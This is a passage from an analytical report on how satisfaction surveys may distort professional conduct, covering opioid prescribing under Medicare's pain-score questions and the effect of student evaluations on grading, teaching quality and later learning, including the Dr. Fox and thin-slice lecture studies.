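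The critics argued that the quickest way to earn an "always" on these questions was to prescribe more opioids. Opioids killed more than 46,000 Americans in 2018, so the harm could be severe. The argument requires evidence that fear of low scores leads doctors to prescribe more. It could hold even if opioids don't raise scores, because doctors may wrongly believe they do.

### What prescribers report

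In the 2012 medical society survey that Zgierska and colleagues analyzed, 131 doctors answered questions about how satisfaction scores affected their practice. About half said the scores had led them to prescribe an inappropriate antibiotic or opioid. A third said they had admitted a patient to the hospital unnecessarily, and 18 percent said they had performed a procedure they believed was unnecessary. Ten of the 52 doctors who added written comments complained about inappropriate opioid prescribing.

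Doctors don't usually volunteer that they have practiced bad medicine, so these answers deserve some weight. But doctors may also find it more comfortable to blame patient surveys than to blame fear of a lawsuit or lack of time, and the questionnaire couldn't separate these causes. The researchers also suggest that some respondents may have earned poor ratings by giving poor care, then used the questionnaire to air their grievances.

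Self-selection also makes the results hard to generalize. Of the doctors who answered, 48 percent, or 63 people, said that the scores had led them to provide inappropriate care. They make up about 1.6 percent of the society's estimated 4,000 members. The true share could be close to that if nearly all the affected doctors replied, or many times higher if they were no more likely to reply than other members. The survey establishes that some doctors believe they have overprescribed because of ratings, but not how common this is.

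Comparing doctors with and without satisfaction-based incentives is more informative. For *The Association of Patient Satisfaction-Based Incentives with Primary Care Physician Opioid Prescribing* (2018), Carrico, Mahoney and colleagues emailed all 1,404 members of the Colorado Academy of Family Physicians, and 146 (10.4 percent) replied. Of the 39 whose employers tied incentives to patient satisfaction, 14 (36 percent) said the surveys had at least a slight impact on their opioid prescribing. Of the 66 whose employers used surveys without incentives, 8 (12 percent) said the same.

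The gap of 24 percentage points is too large for chance alone to explain, though with so few doctors the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 7 to 41 points. Self-selection could still explain it. If the true share was 12 percent in both groups, the survey would still show 36 percent among doctors with incentives if those who felt affected were about four times as likely to answer the email as the others. That is plausible, since nine in ten doctors didn't answer.

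Carrico and colleagues also didn't ask whether the surveys had increased or reduced prescribing. A doctor who took more time to explain alternatives because of the survey could truthfully report an impact, though most people would guess that an impact meant more prescribing. Of the 39 doctors with incentives, 25 reported no impact or said the question didn't apply to them.

Interviews help explain how the pressure might work. *Clinical perspectives on hospitals' role in the opioid epidemic* (Mazurenko, Andraka-Christou and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews with 12 hospital physicians, nine nurses and two nurse practitioners at six hospitals in one Midwestern health system. All but about two thought that hospitals contributed to the opioid epidemic, and several named Medicare's payment policy as a cause. One nurse described a patient with a stomach disorder who kept returning to the emergency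 room instead of seeing a primary care doctor. "For the sake of patient satisfaction scores, we give in," she said.

The same clinicians described other pressures. Emergency departments wanted to discharge patients quickly. Surgeons used preset order forms that included an opioid for everyone who had a knee replacement. One physician said that doctors tended to send patients home with 30 days of pills because a return within 30 days would count against the hospital as a readmission. In that case, too, a quality measure distorted prescribing, but the measure was unrelated to satisfaction. Clinicians also blamed a 2000 report from the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, for encouraging them to treat pain as a "fifth vital sign" alongside pulse and temperature.

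One physician told the interviewers that a hospital "does not get paid" if patients report poorly controlled pain. The actual stake was about 0.06 percent of a hospital's base Medicare payments, if the whole survey determined half a percent, as it roughly does today, and pain was one of eight equal parts. The interviews also began in September 2017, after CMS had decided to stop counting the pain questions. Clinicians may have been remembering earlier years or responding to what managers told them. Either way, a small incentive can have a large effect if the people subject to it think it is large.

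### Prescribing and ratings compared

If opioids raised pain scores much, hospitals that prescribed more of them should have scored better. Lee, Hu and colleagues tested this in 47 Michigan hospitals in a 2017 JAMA study. They compared each hospital's pain scores with the amount of opioids its surgery patients collected in the 30 days after discharge, according to AJMC, a managed-care journal.

At the nine hospitals that prescribed least, the average patient collected the equivalent of fewer than about 47 five-milligram oxycodone tablets. At the nine that prescribed most, the average patient collected more than 62. Nearly the same share of patients said their pain was always well controlled, 69.5 percent at the low-prescribing hospitals and 69.1 percent at the high-prescribing ones. The results held after the researchers accounted for differences in patients' illnesses and earlier opioid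 use.

The scores were nearly identical, but there were only nine hospitals in each group. If hospitals' pain scores typically differ by about 4 points, the comparison could easily miss a real difference of 3 points between the groups. The researchers counted only patients covered by one private insurer. They also measured pills that patients collected after discharge, while the survey asked about pain during the stay, so a hospital that gave opioids freely on the ward and sparingly at discharge would count as a low prescriber.

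Another test of the link is whether ratings fall when a hospital cuts prescriptions. Bloom, Manjunath and colleagues (2021), in *Institutional Reductions in Opioid Prescribing Following Hip Arthroscopy Do Not Change Patient Satisfaction Scores*, studied keyhole hip surgery at a New York hospital that capped discharge prescriptions at 20 opioid tablets in October 2018. The average prescription fell by 56.5 percent, from the equivalent of 33 tablets to about 15. Patients rated their pain control at 4.78 out of 5 before the cap and 4.76 after.

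The average score hardly changed after the cap, but the share of patients who gave a 5, the top-box score, fell by at least 7 points. All 25 patients who had surgery after the cap gave a 4 or 5, so their average of 4.76 means that 19 of them, or 76 percent, gave a 5. Of the 88 earlier patients, four gave a 3 or lower. For their average to be 4.78, between 73 and 81 of them must have given a 5, which is 83 to 92 percent. With only 25 patients after the cap, the drop could easily be chance, but the study can't rule out mild disappointment, which top-box scoring penalizes most.

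Bloom and colleagues cite similar results for other operations. In their earlier study of shoulder replacements, pain ratings did not fall when patients received fewer opioids, and another team found no influence of opioid use on satisfaction after hip and knee replacements. One reason may be that surgeons prescribe far more pills than patients want, so a smaller prescription can leave out pills that patients would not have taken anyway. In a study that AJMC mentions, surgical patients took only 28 percent of their pills.

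Patients who come in hoping for an opioid are a different case. At the California family practice, refusing pain medication lowered a visit's satisfaction rank. Zgierska and colleagues cite research on emergency patients in pain, whose satisfaction depended mainly on adequate pain relief, communication about pain, and receiving opioids by mouth. Patients who got opioids may have been happier simply because they hurt less, which a survey about pain is supposed to detect.

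In a survey that Bloom and colleagues describe, half of the emergency doctors believed that patients are more satisfied when they receive opioids, but only about 30 percent believed that satisfaction scores are higher as a result. Ninety-five percent named patients' expectations as a source of pressure to prescribe opioids at discharge. Patients can exert that pressure during the visit, whether or not they are surveyed afterward.

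None of these comparisons shows whether paying for scores changed anything. Liu, Gauri and Jindal (2021) came closer by comparing the change in scores at hospitals subject to Medicare's payment program with the change over the same period at hospitals outside it. This difference-in-differences design measures the program's effect if both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. The study found that pain management was the only part of the survey that improved under the program.

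That is what the critics would predict, since writing a prescription is quicker than teaching staff to communicate better. But the study did not track prescriptions, and nurses who answered call buttons sooner or doctors who planned pain relief before an operation would produce the same improvement. An effect on only one part of the survey is also more likely to be due to chance than an effect on every part. The study is evidence that hospitals responded to the money, which is part of link 3, but it doesn't show whether they responded by prescribing more opioids.

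### How Medicare dropped the questions

Doctors' organizations pressed for change before most of this research existed. According to Zgierska and colleagues, a 2013 American Medical Association report called on CMS to suspend its use of the pain ratings until they were shown to be a reliable measure of quality. The American Hospital Association also asked CMS to remove the pain questions from the payment formula. CMS proposed to do so in July 2016 (AHA, 2016).

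CMS confirmed the decision on November 1, 2016. In its press release, CMS (2016) said there was "no empirical evidence" that the questions unduly influenced prescribing, but that it wanted to eliminate any financial pressure that clinicians might feel. In a fact sheet the same day, CMS (2016) said it was acting "in an abundance of caution". Hardly anyone had looked for the effect by then, and the Michigan study came out the following year, so CMS's statement meant only that the question was open.

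The change applied to payments from fiscal year 2018, which began in October 2017. On Medicare's current timetable, those payments would depend on patients discharged in 2016, most of whom had already gone home when CMS announced the rule. CMS kept publishing the pain scores, arguing that pain control is an important part of hospital care and that the survey was the only source of nationally comparable data on it, including on disparities between groups of patients.

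CMS was already working on replacement questions when it announced the rule. It tested them on patients discharged from 51 hospitals in early 2016, according to its *Development of a New Communication About Pain Composite Measure for the HCAHPS* (2017). The two it chose asked how often staff talked with patients about how much pain they had, and how often they talked about how to treat it. These questions follow AHRQ's idea of patient experience because they ask patients about conversations, not whether the treatment worked.

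CMS had also tested a question asking whether the staff described the possible side effects of pain medicine in a way the patient could understand, and 24 percent of patients said no. Of all the pain questions, old and new, this is among the closest to asking whether the staff told patients something true and possibly unwelcome. CMS left it out of the new measure because the answers didn't correlate closely with those to the other two questions and distinguished less reliably between hospitals (a reliability of 0.79 with 300 surveys, against 0.88 and 0.90 for the other two). Those are sound statistical reasons, but they show how a survey can lose its most useful question about honesty. HCAHPS does ask separately about the side effects of new medicines in general.

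The test also casts doubt on how much pressure the 2016 decision removed. When CMS used all the pain questions together to predict a patient's overall rating of the hospital, the two old ones, on pain control and on staff doing everything they could, predicted it best. The overall rating still counts toward payment, so if patients whose pain persists give lower overall ratings, hospitals still have a financial reason to relieve pain by whatever means.

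The new questions entered the survey in January 2018, over the objections of the U.S. Pain Foundation, a patients' group. Its concern is understandable, because a hospital could get a perfect score on them by talking about pain a lot without relieving it. The American Society of Anesthesiologists had supported the 2016 change, asked CMS to develop alternative questions, and called for more research on how the pain questions affect prescribing.

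The replacement questions lasted less than two years. In 2018 CMS first proposed removing them from January 2022, according to The Beryl Institute (2023), a patient-experience organization. That fall Congress passed the SUPPORT Act, a law on the opioid crisis, and in November CMS moved the date up to October 2019. CMS (2018) cited the new law, a recommendation from a presidential commission on the crisis, and the wish to avoid encouraging overprescribing. It explained that even questions about conversations could pressure hospital staff to prescribe more opioids to raise their scores. It's hard to see how talking about pain more often would require more opioids.

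CMS had planned to publish the first results of the new questions in October 2020. But *CAHPS Insider November 2019* (2019), a newsletter from the survey vendor NRC Health, told hospitals that they would see their scores in private reports until July 2020 and that the public would not see them. In June 2020, after CMS had withdrawn the communication questions, Mazurenko and colleagues recommended studying whether those questions would alter prescribing.

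Comparing opioid prescribing before and after the pain questions stopped counting is a poor test of the survey's effect, because several other policies aimed at the same prescriptions took effect around the same time. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention issued prescribing guidelines in 2016, New York limited first prescriptions for acute pain to seven days that year, and Medicare introduced its own limits in 2017. Researchers would need to find hospitals that faced all the other changes and not this one to isolate the survey's effect. Hospitals can also still ask about pain in questions they add themselves, or in a separate Press Ganey survey, as the New York hospital did.

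### Patients who choose a more willing doctor

Patients can reward doctors who prescribe by switching to them as well as by rating them highly. One nurse in the interviews remembered patients calling the hospital to ask which doctor was on duty, because they knew that some would give them drugs and others wouldn't.

In a preliminary draft, *Breaking Bad Opioid Sorting*, Ng, Sagl and Xiang (2026) estimate how much this matters. They used 2016 to 2022 insurance claims from the New York City area for 11,909 privately insured people with chronic pain who had received at least one opioid prescription. Some doctors prescribed opioids at far higher rates than others, and adjusting for patients' recorded illnesses barely reduced the differences.

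The economists then modeled each visit:

prescription = doctor's tendency + patient's tendency + year + chance

They could separate doctors from patients because some patients switched. If a patient's chance of getting an opioid rises when she moves to a new doctor, the model attributes the rise to the doctor. The researchers sorted doctors and patients into ten groups each, since most people switch too rarely to give a reliable estimate for every individual. The part of the variation that doctors and patients explain then divides up as follows:

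Var(doctor + patient) = Var(doctor) + Var(patient) + 2 × Cov(doctor, patient)

The covariance at the end measures sorting, the extra variation that arises when patients inclined toward opioids see doctors inclined to prescribe them. Suppose one doctor would prescribe opioids to 20 percent of typical patients and another to 30 percent, and that patients who want opioids are 10 points more likely to get them, while those who don't are 10 points less likely. If all the patients who want opioids see the second doctor and all the others see the first, the first doctor's rate becomes 10 percent and the second's 40 percent. Sorting has widened the gap from 10 points to 30, even though neither doctor has become more or less willing to prescribe.

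| Source of the variation in prescribing | Share |
|---|---|
| Patients' own needs and preferences | about 60% |
| Sorting of patients among doctors | about 29% |
| Doctors' own tendency to prescribe | about 11% |

Ng and colleagues conclude that sorting accounts for roughly three times as much of the variation as doctors' own tendencies. Their main estimate of the ratio is 2.6, and it ranges from about 2.3 to 4.5 when they change the sample or the method. For 44 of 45 pairs of doctor groups, patients' chances of a prescription rose after a move to a more generous doctor by about as much as they fell after a move the other way, which suggests that patients weren't simply switching when their pain got worse.

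The draft is less convincing on why patients sort. It attributes nearly all of the sorting to "non-medical preferences", but that category includes everything about a patient that's missing from the insurance claims data, such as how much pain she is in. If one of two women with the same diagnosis is in much more pain and looks for a doctor who will treat it with opioids, the model counts her search as non-medical. Some of what the title calls bad sorting may be patients finding adequate treatment.

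Sorting makes it harder to reduce prescribing by targeting individual doctors. When Ng and colleagues simulated removing the 10 percent of doctors with the highest prescribing rates, total opioid prescriptions fell by only 12 percent, because many of their patients found the next most willing doctor. Prescriptions fell by 22 percent when the simulation assigned those patients to other doctors at random, but most of the patients would rather go without care than accept a random doctor. Having every doctor prescribe according to medical need alone cut prescriptions by 21 percent without driving patients away, although this result depends on the same doubtful line between medical and non-medical reasons.

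Doctors also have an incentive to please patients because patients can leave, just as users of an AI assistant can switch to a competitor. A doctor who refuses opioids may lose the patient, and because pay usually depends far more on volume than on satisfaction scores, this could cost her more than a lower survey score would. Ng and colleagues' model assumes that doctors don't consider this risk when prescribing, so the draft is evidence that patients choose among doctors, but it doesn't test whether doctors prescribe more to keep them.

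Patients who leave a doctor also stop filling out her surveys. If she becomes stricter about opioids, her score may drop at first and then recover as disappointed patients go elsewhere and her practice shrinks.

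## Randomly assigned classes: grades, ratings and later learning

Students who want good grades may look for teachers who give them, just as patients who want opioids look for doctors who prescribe them. This makes it hard to learn much from comparing teachers' ratings. A few institutions avoid the problem by assigning students to teachers at random, giving everyone the same exam, and requiring them all to take the same later courses. Economists studied two of these institutions and found that, at both, students of well-rated teachers tended to do slightly worse later.

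### Why grades and ratings rise together

Students who expect higher grades generally give higher ratings. Kotchen and Love (2004), in *Grades, Course Evaluations, and Academic Incentives*, cite a survey of the research that found an average correlation of about 0.31, so grades and ratings share roughly a tenth of their variation.

This correlation alone doesn't show whether teachers get lower ratings for giving honest low marks. It could arise because students give higher ratings in return for undeserved A's, or because good teaching helps students learn more, earn better grades and rate their teachers highly. In the second case, the ratings are accurate. Defenders of evaluations favor this explanation, which researchers call the teacher effectiveness theory.

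Good teaching can't fully explain the correlation between grades and ratings, because it also appears among students in the same class with the same teacher. Stroebe (2020), in *Student Evaluations of Teaching Encourages Poor Teaching and Contributes to Grade Inflation*, describes a test in which Greenwald and Gillmore asked students to rate the teacher's handwriting, how well they could hear the teacher, and the quality of the classroom. Students who expected better grades tended to rate all of these higher, even though they had sat in the same room and read the same writing as their classmates.

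However, the correlation disappeared when the researchers compared class averages, which universities use to judge teachers. Generous ratings from students expecting an A can cancel out harsh ratings from students expecting a C. A teacher gains from this bias only if she leads her class to expect higher grades than her colleagues' classes do.

In a 1983 study that Kotchen and Love describe, one professor taught two sections of a course and graded one more leniently. That section rated the professor 0.6 points higher on a seven-point scale, though with only two sections, some other difference between the groups could account for part of the gap. In a much larger dataset from Duke University, students expecting an A had nearly twice the odds of rating a professor "good" or better as students expecting a B. For example, if 70 percent of the B students gave such a rating, just over 80 percent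 of the A students would. Stroebe reports that when Wellesley College capped average grades in its lenient departments, the share of students who strongly recommended their professors fell by 5 percent.

Lenient grading therefore seems to raise ratings moderately. For comparison, Stroebe cites an experiment in which handing out chocolate bars on the day of the evaluation raised the average rating from 3.85 to 4.07.

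### Calculus at the Air Force Academy

In *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, Carrell and West (2010) analyzed the records of 10,534 students who attended the US Air Force Academy between 2000 and 2007. The data cover 421 teachers and 2,820 classes averaging 20 students. The registrar's software spreads women and recruited athletes evenly among the classes and otherwise assigns students at random, so students cannot choose or avoid a teacher in a required course. Carrell and West compared the real classes with thousands of simulated random ones and found no sign that more able students ended up with particular professors.

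Their main results concern introductory calculus, because professors there can't be lenient. Every class follows the same syllabus and takes the same exam at the same time. One professor marks the first question for every student, another marks the second, and so on. No professor can set extra quizzes or give marks for participation. If one professor's students regularly score higher than similar students in other classes, the likely reason is how that professor taught.

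All students then take further courses that build on calculus, including physics, statistics and aeronautics, again with randomly assigned professors. Suppose one calculus professor spends the last few weeks drilling the types of problem that will be on the exam, while another explains why the methods work. The first professor's students may score higher in calculus and then struggle in aeronautics, where they have to apply the methods to unfamiliar problems.

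Carrell and West estimated each professor's effect with a model of this form:

score = student's background + semester + professor's effect + class's effect + chance

The class's effect covers anything specific to one group, such as classmates who study well together. The model can separate it from the professor's effect because professors teach several classes. The researchers separately estimated each calculus professor's effect on calculus scores and on the same students' scores in the later courses.

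Professors made a modest difference to scores in both calculus and later courses. A professor one standard deviation better than average raised calculus scores by about 5 percent of a standard deviation, or 0.6 percent of the final score. The effect on later courses was about the same size. But professors who did well on one measure often did not do well on the other, as the table shows. Its figures are in standard deviations of the professors' estimated effects.

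| Professor | Effect on calculus scores | Effect on later courses |
|---|---|---|
| More than three years' teaching experience | 0.79 lower | 0.66 higher |
| Associate or full professor, compared with a lecturer | 0.69 lower | 0.70 higher |
| Rated one point higher for helping students learn | 0.54 higher | 0.45 lower |
| Rated one point higher for how much students learned | 0.59 higher | 0.47 lower |

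On all six evaluation questions that Carrell and West report, students of better-rated professors did better in calculus and worse in later courses. The professor with the worst effect on students' later results ranked sixth in student evaluations and seventh in calculus scores. Students apparently judged how much they had learned by how ready they felt for the exam. Similarly, the cancer patients who praised their doctors' explanations were more likely to misunderstand what chemotherapy could do.

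The evidence that higher ratings go with worse later results is weaker than the table suggests. The model's direct estimate of the correlation between professors' effects on calculus and on later courses is only about −0.15, with a confidence interval wide enough to include any correlation. When Carrell and West instead ranked the professors by their estimated effects, the correlation was −0.68. The evaluation results rely on those same estimates. If students simply rewarded good calculus results (a rank correlation of 0.36), ratings would show a correlation of about 0.36 × −0.68 = −0.24 with later results, not far from the −0.31 that Carrell and West found. So if the −0.68 is exaggerated, much of the ratings penalty for better long-term teaching is too. An earlier version of the paper, which covered all subjects, described evaluations as "poor predictors" of later achievement, which is a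 weaker claim.

Even taken at face value, the estimates imply only a small harm to students. A professor rated one point higher would lower her students' later scores by about 2 percent of a standard deviation (0.45 × 0.05), which is a fraction of a point in a course marked out of 100.

The cause is also uncertain. All the professors see the exam in advance, so the less experienced ones may teach to it more closely. Carrell and West also suggest that students who did badly in calculus may have worked harder afterwards to repair their grades. In that case, poor teaching in calculus could lead to better grades in later courses.

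### Later grades at Bocconi

Braga, Paccagnella and Pellizzari (2011), in *Evaluating students' evaluations of professors*, did a similar study at Bocconi, a private university in Milan. They used management, economics, and law and management students who entered in 1998, because that year the university randomly assigned students to a new class for each compulsory course. Teachers of the same course had to follow the same syllabus, and exam questions were identical within each degree program.

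Braga and colleagues measured teaching effectiveness in 230 classes by the grades students earned in their other compulsory courses that term and afterwards. They adjusted for factors including admission test scores, school grades, class size, lecture times, and teachers' age and rank. On average, having the most effective teacher in a course instead of the least effective raised a student's other grades by 0.8 points on Italy's 30-point scale. The researchers estimate that this is worth about 1.4 percent of a graduate's starting pay.

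Students filled in their evaluations in class, usually in the last week of term. A teacher who was one standard deviation more effective received an overall rating about half a standard deviation lower, enough to move her from the median to the 31st percentile. Teachers whose students did well on the teacher's own exam got ratings about a quarter of a standard deviation higher.

Lenient marking could explain part of that last result, because Bocconi's teachers marked their own students' papers, although a course coordinator checked for large differences. Students rated the teacher before taking the exam, so they could only reward the grades they expected. Lenient marking doesn't explain why effective teachers got lower ratings, though, since other teachers gave most of the later grades.

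Braga and colleagues also tested whether students were making up for a bad teacher by working harder later. They recalculated each teacher's effectiveness after adjusting for the students' grades in all previous courses, and the results barely changed. This makes the Bocconi result more convincing than the Air Force one on this point, although it comes from one cohort at one university. The penalty for effective teaching is also much larger at Bocconi. The effect on students is still small. If a teacher rated one standard deviation higher is half a standard deviation less effective, that teacher's students score about 0.15 points lower out of 30 in each later course.

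### Why students may rate good teaching lower

Good teaching can be hard work for students, which is the basis of Braga and colleagues' explanation. They divide teaching into real teaching, which helps only students who make an effort, and teaching to the test, which gives everyone about the same grade. A student's grade is

x = μh(e) + (1 − μ)x̄

Here μ is the share of real teaching, h(e) is the grade a student earns through effort e, and x̄ is the grade that comes from test drill alone. Students care about their grade minus the burden of effort, e²/2η, where η is the student's ability, and they rate the teacher by how well off this leaves them.

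In the simplest case, where h(e) = e, a student's grade under pure real teaching equals her effort, and her best choice is an effort equal to her ability. Take a student with an ability of 30 and a drill grade of 20. With real teaching, she gets a 30, minus 15 for the work involved, for a net benefit of 15. With drill, she gets a 20 for no work. She learns more and gets a better grade from the real teacher, yet rates the drill teacher higher. Only students with an ability above 40 would prefer the real teacher.

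The theory predicts that more able students will reward effective teachers more. At Bocconi, ratings from classes with many high-scoring students matched the teachers' effectiveness more closely. Students also gave lower ratings on cold and rainy days, which fits the idea that their ratings reflect their own well-being.

### How evaluations can reduce studying

Kotchen and Love add the teacher's side of the exchange with a model of one student, one professor and a university that decides how much evaluations and research count.

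The student divides her time between studying (t) and everything else (1 − t). Her grade depends on her study time and on the average grade the professor sets for the course (ḡ). She studies until the free time she would lose by studying another hour matters as much to her as the grade improvement she would gain. If the professor raises ḡ, she gets a better grade for the same study time, so an extra point is worth less to her and she studies less.

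In this model, a professor divides her time between preparing classes (e) and research (1 − e). She wants good evaluations, which depend on both the grades she gives (ḡ) and her preparation, but she also wants to do research and wants her student to study. She therefore raises grades until the added benefit she gets from better evaluations equals her added loss from the student studying less.

In Kotchen and Love's worked example, the professor maximizes

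α ln(ḡ + e − 1) + β ln(1 − e) + ln t

The three terms are her evaluation, her research and her student's study time. The university sets α, the weight on evaluations, and β, the weight on research. The student's best choice is t = 1 − ḡ, so each increase in the average grade reduces study time by the same amount. Solving for the professor's choices gives

ḡ = (α + β) / (1 + α + β) and e = (1 + α) / (1 + α + β)

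| Weight on evaluations (α) | Weight on research (β) | Average grade (0 to 1) | Professor's preparation | Student's study time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

In the model, doubling the weight on evaluations makes the professor prepare more, as the university hoped. But she also grades more leniently, and the student cuts her study time by a quarter. In the more general version of the model, the professor may even prepare less, because raising grades is an easier way to get good ratings. If the university holds the average grade constant, she can improve her ratings only by teaching better, so giving evaluations more weight has the intended effect.

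The model assumes that leniency raises ratings, so it can't be evidence for that. It also assumes that leniency adds the same amount to a student's grade however much she studies. If leniency puts an A within reach of students who had given up on one, some of them might study more. But the evidence on study time mostly fits the model. Stroebe cites an analysis of nearly 8,000 classes, which estimated that students study almost an hour less per week when they expect a grade one point higher. Some of the courses where students expected higher grades may have had less to learn, though.

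### The case for evaluations

Besides the simple correlation between grades and ratings, defenders of student ratings can cite multisection studies, in which several teachers teach sections of the same course and all the students take a common exam. These studies test whether students learn more in sections that rate their teacher higher. A 1981 meta-analysis by Cohen combined 67 such studies and found an average correlation of 0.43 between a section's rating of its teacher and its exam results. That would be a respectable correlation for any measure of job performance.

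Later analysis has weakened this evidence considerably. According to Stroebe, more than a third of Cohen's studies had ten or fewer sections. Chance can easily shift a correlation from ten sections by 0.3 or more, and small studies with striking results are more likely to be published. Uttl and colleagues combined 97 multisection studies in 2017. The correlation fell to 0.12 after they corrected for the effect of small studies, and it was −0.06 when they included only studies that accounted for students' prior knowledge or ability. The same team reported in 2019 that the average correlation was 0.58 in the 15 studies whose authors had ties to companies selling evaluation systems, and 0.18 in the other 82. A French university study of 1,177 sections, which had compulsory evaluations and wasn't in the meta-analysis, found a correlation of 0.04.

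These results suggest that ratings are almost unrelated to how much students learned for the exam, which is a different problem from rewarding bad teaching. At the Air Force Academy, higher ratings were associated with better exam results, perhaps because the professors there had seen the exam. This partly supports the defenders of ratings, since it shows that students can reward real improvement in something they can see, even where leniency is impossible.

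Leniency also leaves most of the variation in ratings unexplained. In two studies that Stroebe cites, students' ratings of a teacher correlated with how lenient they thought the teacher was at 0.45 and 0.23, which corresponds to about 20 and 5 percent of the variation. The rest could reflect other complaints, such as that a teacher was disorganized or never answered questions. Some strict teachers may also deserve poor ratings. Stroebe quotes Abrami and d'Apollonia, who defended ratings by arguing that standards can be too high or too low for students to learn, and that ratings identify teachers who find the right balance.

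Stroebe's answer is to look at how students do in later courses, because a lenient grade in introductory statistics won't help anyone in advanced statistics. In all six studies he found that did this, higher ratings went with higher grades in the current course. In five, including the Air Force and Bocconi studies, higher ratings also went with worse results in later courses, and the sixth found no relationship. The agreement is impressive, but counting studies gives each one the same weight. One of the five covered only 12 teachers, and Stroebe says only the Air Force and Bocconi studies used random assignment.

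Later grades are also an imperfect measure of teaching. In *The Academic and Labor Market Returns of University Professors*, Braga and colleagues matched Bocconi's records with Italian tax records and found that teachers' effects on students' grades and on their earnings were only mildly correlated. A teacher who looks mediocre on later grades may still have taught something useful. The evidence therefore supports link 1 of the critics' chain in that students reward teachers for things other than lasting learning. There is less evidence that students penalize teachers for lasting learning, and the measured harm that link 4 requires is small.

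### Whether teachers grade for ratings

Evaluations affect teachers' careers, as link 2 requires. In a 2010 survey that Stroebe cites, 94 percent of colleges collected them, and they were usually deans' main source of information about classroom teaching. The evidence on link 3, that teachers change what they do as a result, relies heavily on teachers' own accounts. At one Wisconsin university, 38 percent of those who answered a survey said evaluations had led them to make their courses easier, and 22 percent said they covered less material. At a California university, 72 percent of the teachers who answered a survey thought evaluations encourage their colleagues to water down courses. Both surveys were small, and teachers with poor ratings had a reason to blame the system, as did the doctors who blamed satisfaction scores for bad prescriptions.

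Grading records provide some independent support for link 3. At a medium-sized state university, average grades were half a grade point higher in classes taught by teachers without tenure, who have the most to lose from a bad rating, than in classes taught by tenured teachers. But the two groups may teach different courses. The Air Force results suggest another explanation, since less experienced teachers there got better exam results without any leniency.

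Stroebe goes further and blames evaluations for much of the rise in American grades. By 2006, 43 percent of letter grades were A's, 28 percentage points more than in 1960. The timing only partly fits this explanation. Grades rose steeply in the 1960s, but in 1973 only 29 percent of colleges collected evaluations. By 1983, 68 percent did, yet grades had been level for much of the decade in between. Grades began to climb again in the 1980s, as evaluations became a major source of information for judging teachers. But tuition was also outpacing family incomes then, and students were becoming more focused on their careers.

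## Lecture experiments: delivery, fluency and the feeling of learning

Lenient grading explains only part of the variation in teachers' ratings, and a lecturer's manner may explain some of the rest. This is hard to test with records of real courses, because a teacher who speaks well may also know the subject better. Psychologists have therefore run experiments that vary the lecturer's delivery and keep the material the same.

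### The Dr. Fox lecture

In 1973 Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly published a study in which a professional actor lectured on "Mathematical Game Theory as Applied to Physician Education", a subject he knew nothing about. Introduced as Dr. Fox, with a distinguished fake biography, he talked for an hour, contradicting himself and mixing empty jargon with jokes and references to unrelated subjects, and then took questions for half an hour. The 55 people who heard him, in three audiences, found the lecture clear and stimulating, and none realized it was nonsense, according to Armstrong (1980). Nine said they had read his publications, according to Kurtz (2014), *Reevaluating ‘Dr. Fox Effect,’ Study Finds Students Can Spot a Nonsensical Lesson*.

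The researchers suggested that students' satisfaction may be little more than an illusion of having learned. Critics of student evaluations have cited the study ever since, but it is weak support for them. There was no control group, so we don't know whether the same actor would have done better with a real lecture. The researchers neither tested what anyone had learned nor asked about it. Their questionnaire had eight yes-or-no questions, and people tend to answer yes whatever the question. Some critics of the study also objected that the audience were professionals, not students. This is only partly fair, because *Footage of the Michael Fox lecture* reports that 33 of the 55 were taking a graduate course.

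Eyal Peer and Elisha Babad re-examined the study in *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited* (2014). They showed the original video to university students and tried to eliminate the favorable ratings. They dropped the introduction that called Dr. Fox a world expert, reversed the wording of the questions, replaced yes-or-no answers with six-point scales, and warned students about the tendency to agree. They also showed the video to graduate students who had studied game theory. The ratings stayed favorable every time, but almost all the students said they had not learned anything.

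Dr. Fox can therefore score well when students rate how clear and stimulating he was, but probably not when they report what they learned. This partly supports student evaluations. But a lecture with no content is an extreme case. Students may notice that they learned nothing from it and still be unable to tell which of two real lessons taught them more.

A follow-up experiment, described in Discover's *Boys and girls, please open your textbooks to page 69*, varied both the delivery and the amount of content. The 207 students then rated the lecture and took a 26-question test. They gave expressive lectures higher ratings and also learned more from them, perhaps because they paid more attention. The problem for evaluations is that the amount of content affected ratings only when the delivery was dull. When the delivery was expressive, students learned more from lectures that covered more material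 but rated them no higher.

### Half a minute without sound

Ambady and Rosenthal (1993), in *Half a Minute*, went further and removed the words altogether. They cut three ten-second clips from videos of each of 13 graduate students teaching classes at a private university. Nine undergraduates who didn't know the teachers watched the clips with the sound off and rated each teacher on 15 qualities, such as warmth and confidence. The average of these ratings correlated at 0.76 with the evaluations the teachers' own students gave at the end of the semester.

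| How the teacher looked to strangers | Correlation with students' evaluations |
|---|---|
| Optimistic | 0.84 |
| Confident | 0.82 |
| Dominant | 0.79 |
| Warm | 0.67 |
| Competent | 0.56 |
| Honest | 0.32 |

With 13 teachers, a correlation has to be at least about 0.55 to be statistically significant, so the correlation for looking honest could be due to chance. The strangers also agreed less about who looked honest than about who looked confident, which would lower the correlation for honesty.

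The overall figure of 0.76 is also uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.36 to 0.92. It is probably too high for teachers in general, because the university's teaching center chose these 13 to cover a wide range of evaluations. In later tests with shorter clips, the correlation was 0.44 for five-second clips and 0.71 for two-second clips. Less footage should not be more informative, so this difference gives an idea of how much chance affects the results. The basic result has held up in a larger sample of 67 courses, where Babad, Avni-Babad and Rosenthal found that ratings of nine-second clips could predict evaluations (*Prediction of students' evaluations from brief instances of professors' nonverbal behavior*).

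Physical attractiveness doesn't seem to explain the correlation, since adjusting for it only lowered the figure from 0.76 to 0.74. Movement mattered more, and teachers who fidgeted with their hands got much lower evaluations.

The study doesn't show that students rate a performance and ignore what the teacher says. The strangers knew nothing about the content, but a teacher may look confident because she knows her subject and prepared the class well, so students could be rating either her manner or her substance. Ambady and Rosenthal treated the evaluations as a valid measure of good teaching, and took their result to mean that people judge strangers accurately. They recommended that future research use student learning as the criterion. Without a measure of learning, the study shows that students' opinions after a whole semester are close to what a stranger can see in seconds, but not whether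 those opinions are right.

### Polished and halting versions of one lecture

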